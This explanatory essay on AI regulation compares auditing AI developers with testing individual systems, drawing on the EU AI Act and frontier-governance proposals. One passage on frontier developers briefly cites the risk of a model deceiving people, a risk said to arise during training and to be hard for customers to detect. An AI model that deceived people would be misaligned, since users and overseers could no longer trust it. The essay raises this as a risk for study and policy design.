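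### Faults that only one kind of evidence reveals

More assessment hours would not reveal every fault, because some faults leave no trace in the evidence the assessor examines. The examples in the table are invented.

| Fault | Audit of the company | Test of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Any engineer can change the stadium system's matching threshold without approval | Finds it in the access rights | Misses it unless someone has already changed the threshold |
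| A former employee can still copy the face recognition model | Finds it in the list of active accounts | Misses it |
| Nobody reads complaints from applicants whom the CV tool rejected | Finds it in the complaints records | Misses it |
| The CV tool marks people down for listing education before work experience | Misses it unless the company tested for it | Finds it by reordering the same CV |
| The cancer software relies on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images | Usually misses it | Finds it with scans from another hospital |
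| A supplier updated the CV tool's language model last night | Finds that the company has no warning system | Finds that the rankings changed, but not why |
| An employer rejects everyone below the top 20 without reading their CVs | Misses it | Misses it |

In the first three rows, the system may work perfectly on the day of the test, but the company could not prevent a later problem or would not notice it. In the fourth and fifth rows, the engineers may have followed every procedure and still built a system that learned the wrong pattern from its data. Machine learning makes this second group larger because developers do not write the rules that the model follows.

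Good products can also fail under either method. A careful auditor may reject a company with disorganised records even though its CV-screening tool treats applicants fairly, and an accurate system can fail a strict test by chance.

### The case for assessing each system

A provider's regular management reviews do not help an applicant whom its CV-screening tool wrongly rejects. The harm comes from one system in one use, and only evidence about that system can contradict the provider's claim that it works. Renda and colleagues similarly concluded in 2021 that AI risks depend heavily on the context and the specific use.

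AI agents illustrate what an audit of a company can miss. Nannini and colleagues observe that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that uses external tools. The legal duties that apply to an agent, however, depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. A company could use the same model, engineers and procedures to build one agent that answers questions about parcels and another that screens job applicants. An audit of the company would treat the two as nearly identical, although only the second can affect whether someone gets a job.

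The Commission's research service, the JRC, finds that international work on AI standards tends to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, which is fundamentally different from protecting individuals from an AI system. For example, a biased CV tool that is popular with employers may pose little risk to its maker's objectives. The management standard EN 18286 answers part of this criticism by defining quality as compliance with regulation, but a company can still aim for compliance and fail to achieve it.

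This position is weak because test results become more outdated with every update. It also works badly for general-purpose models, because no assessor could test every use that customers will find for them.

### The case for assessing the developer

The fullest argument for looking at companies concerns the developers of the most powerful models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that American law regulate these developers as firms, for example by covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI.

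They also argue that a model is a poor target for a rule because the technology changes faster than the law, and much faster than a list of the biggest developers. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a preview of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which improved by reasoning for longer before they answered. O1-mini beat many leading models of the time at coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

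They also describe dangers that no test of a model would reveal. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was meant to prevent both. It might use a model internally but never sell it. Two models that are each fairly safe could be dangerous together, for instance if one is a capable agent and the other, much weaker, has secret data on biological weapons.

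Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's financial product than a drug, because its safety depends on how the developer monitors and protects it every day. After a drug leaves the factory, its maker does not usually do anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve the drug itself. They supervise banks because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight.

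They anticipate the objection that harm depends on use. Some of the worst risks, such as a model deceiving people, arise during training, and customers can do little to detect them. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. They argue that under a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment merely because it advertised a job on social media.

This is a strong argument about frontier developers, of which they count five to ten in the United States. It hardly touches the examples in this reference. Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly leave aside narrow systems, including facial recognition, and the maker of a CV tool is unlikely to spend $1 billion a year. They also accept that rules on models and uses have some role. And bank supervisors return constantly and can demand changes, so the analogy supports continuous supervision much better than it supports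 a certificate with an annual visit. (Bank supervision did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008 either.)

If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, the company can also pass by weakening the framework. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, contends that all three leading developers have weakened their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years.

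Several proposals would put other bodies in charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, under government oversight, certify developers that volunteer. In return, certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection might attract companies, but if a certificate were granted carelessly, victims would also lose a claim for compensation. An article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation, now under consideration in the US executive branch, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics of the organisation fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling.

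Some duties of this kind already exist. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that three American states have laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evidence about the organisation from developers of the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The developer must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Testing the model could not show whether the developer had done any of this.

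### The case for requiring both

On paper, the AI Act already takes the third position and requires both kinds of evidence. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists a quality management system and technical documentation among the things a provider must prepare. The argument for requiring both is that each covers what the other misses. The audit gives some reason to expect that later versions will be as good as the one the assessor tested, and the test shows whether the company's procedures produce a good system.

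*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes a similar division for the standards. General standards would set the duties shared by all sectors, such as how to manage risks, and a profile for each sector would set the thresholds and acceptance criteria. The CV tool and the cancer software could then follow the same procedure for deciding what to test, but the medical profile would set how many cancers the software may miss. This would give auditors an outside figure to compare a provider's results with, which they now lack even when the provider has a procedure.

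Combining a product test with an audit costs more than using either alone, and it may add less protection than it appears to. Suppose the test misses 30% of unsafe systems and the audit misses 40%. If their failures are unrelated, only 12% of unsafe systems get past both. But if both assessors rely on the same false file, they may make the same mistakes, and up to 30% could get through. PIP had both an approved quality system and an approved design file. The second check is worth paying for only if the assessor gathers some of the evidence independently, for example by testing the version customers are running and tracing it back through the company's logs.

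### Where the disagreement is about facts

Part of the dispute disappears once each side says which products it means, since someone worried about stolen models and someone worried about unfair rejections can both be right. The rest depends on facts that researchers could establish.

The most useful evidence would show how alike a company's products are. Auditing the company and sampling its files is efficient if a company with one bad file usually has several, but the sample will keep missing faults that are scattered. An authority could find out which is the case by reading every file from ten providers and comparing the result with what a sample of four would have shown. This would cost little compared with the sums in the Commission's forecasts.

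The sides also differ on how quickly test results go out of date. If a retrained face recognition model nearly always performs like its predecessor, an assessor can test it rarely and should spend the money on one thorough examination of the product. If performance for particular groups often changes between versions, the provider's own testing between assessments matters more, and so does auditing that testing. The test reports that providers already hold for past versions would show how often performance changes.

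It is less clear how to measure whether auditors can tell a well-run AI company from one with well-written procedures. Researchers would have to audit a group of providers, test their systems independently on the same data, and check whether the providers with better audit results also had better systems. If not, the case for letting an audit replace any product testing would be very weak, even for companies that sell many systems.
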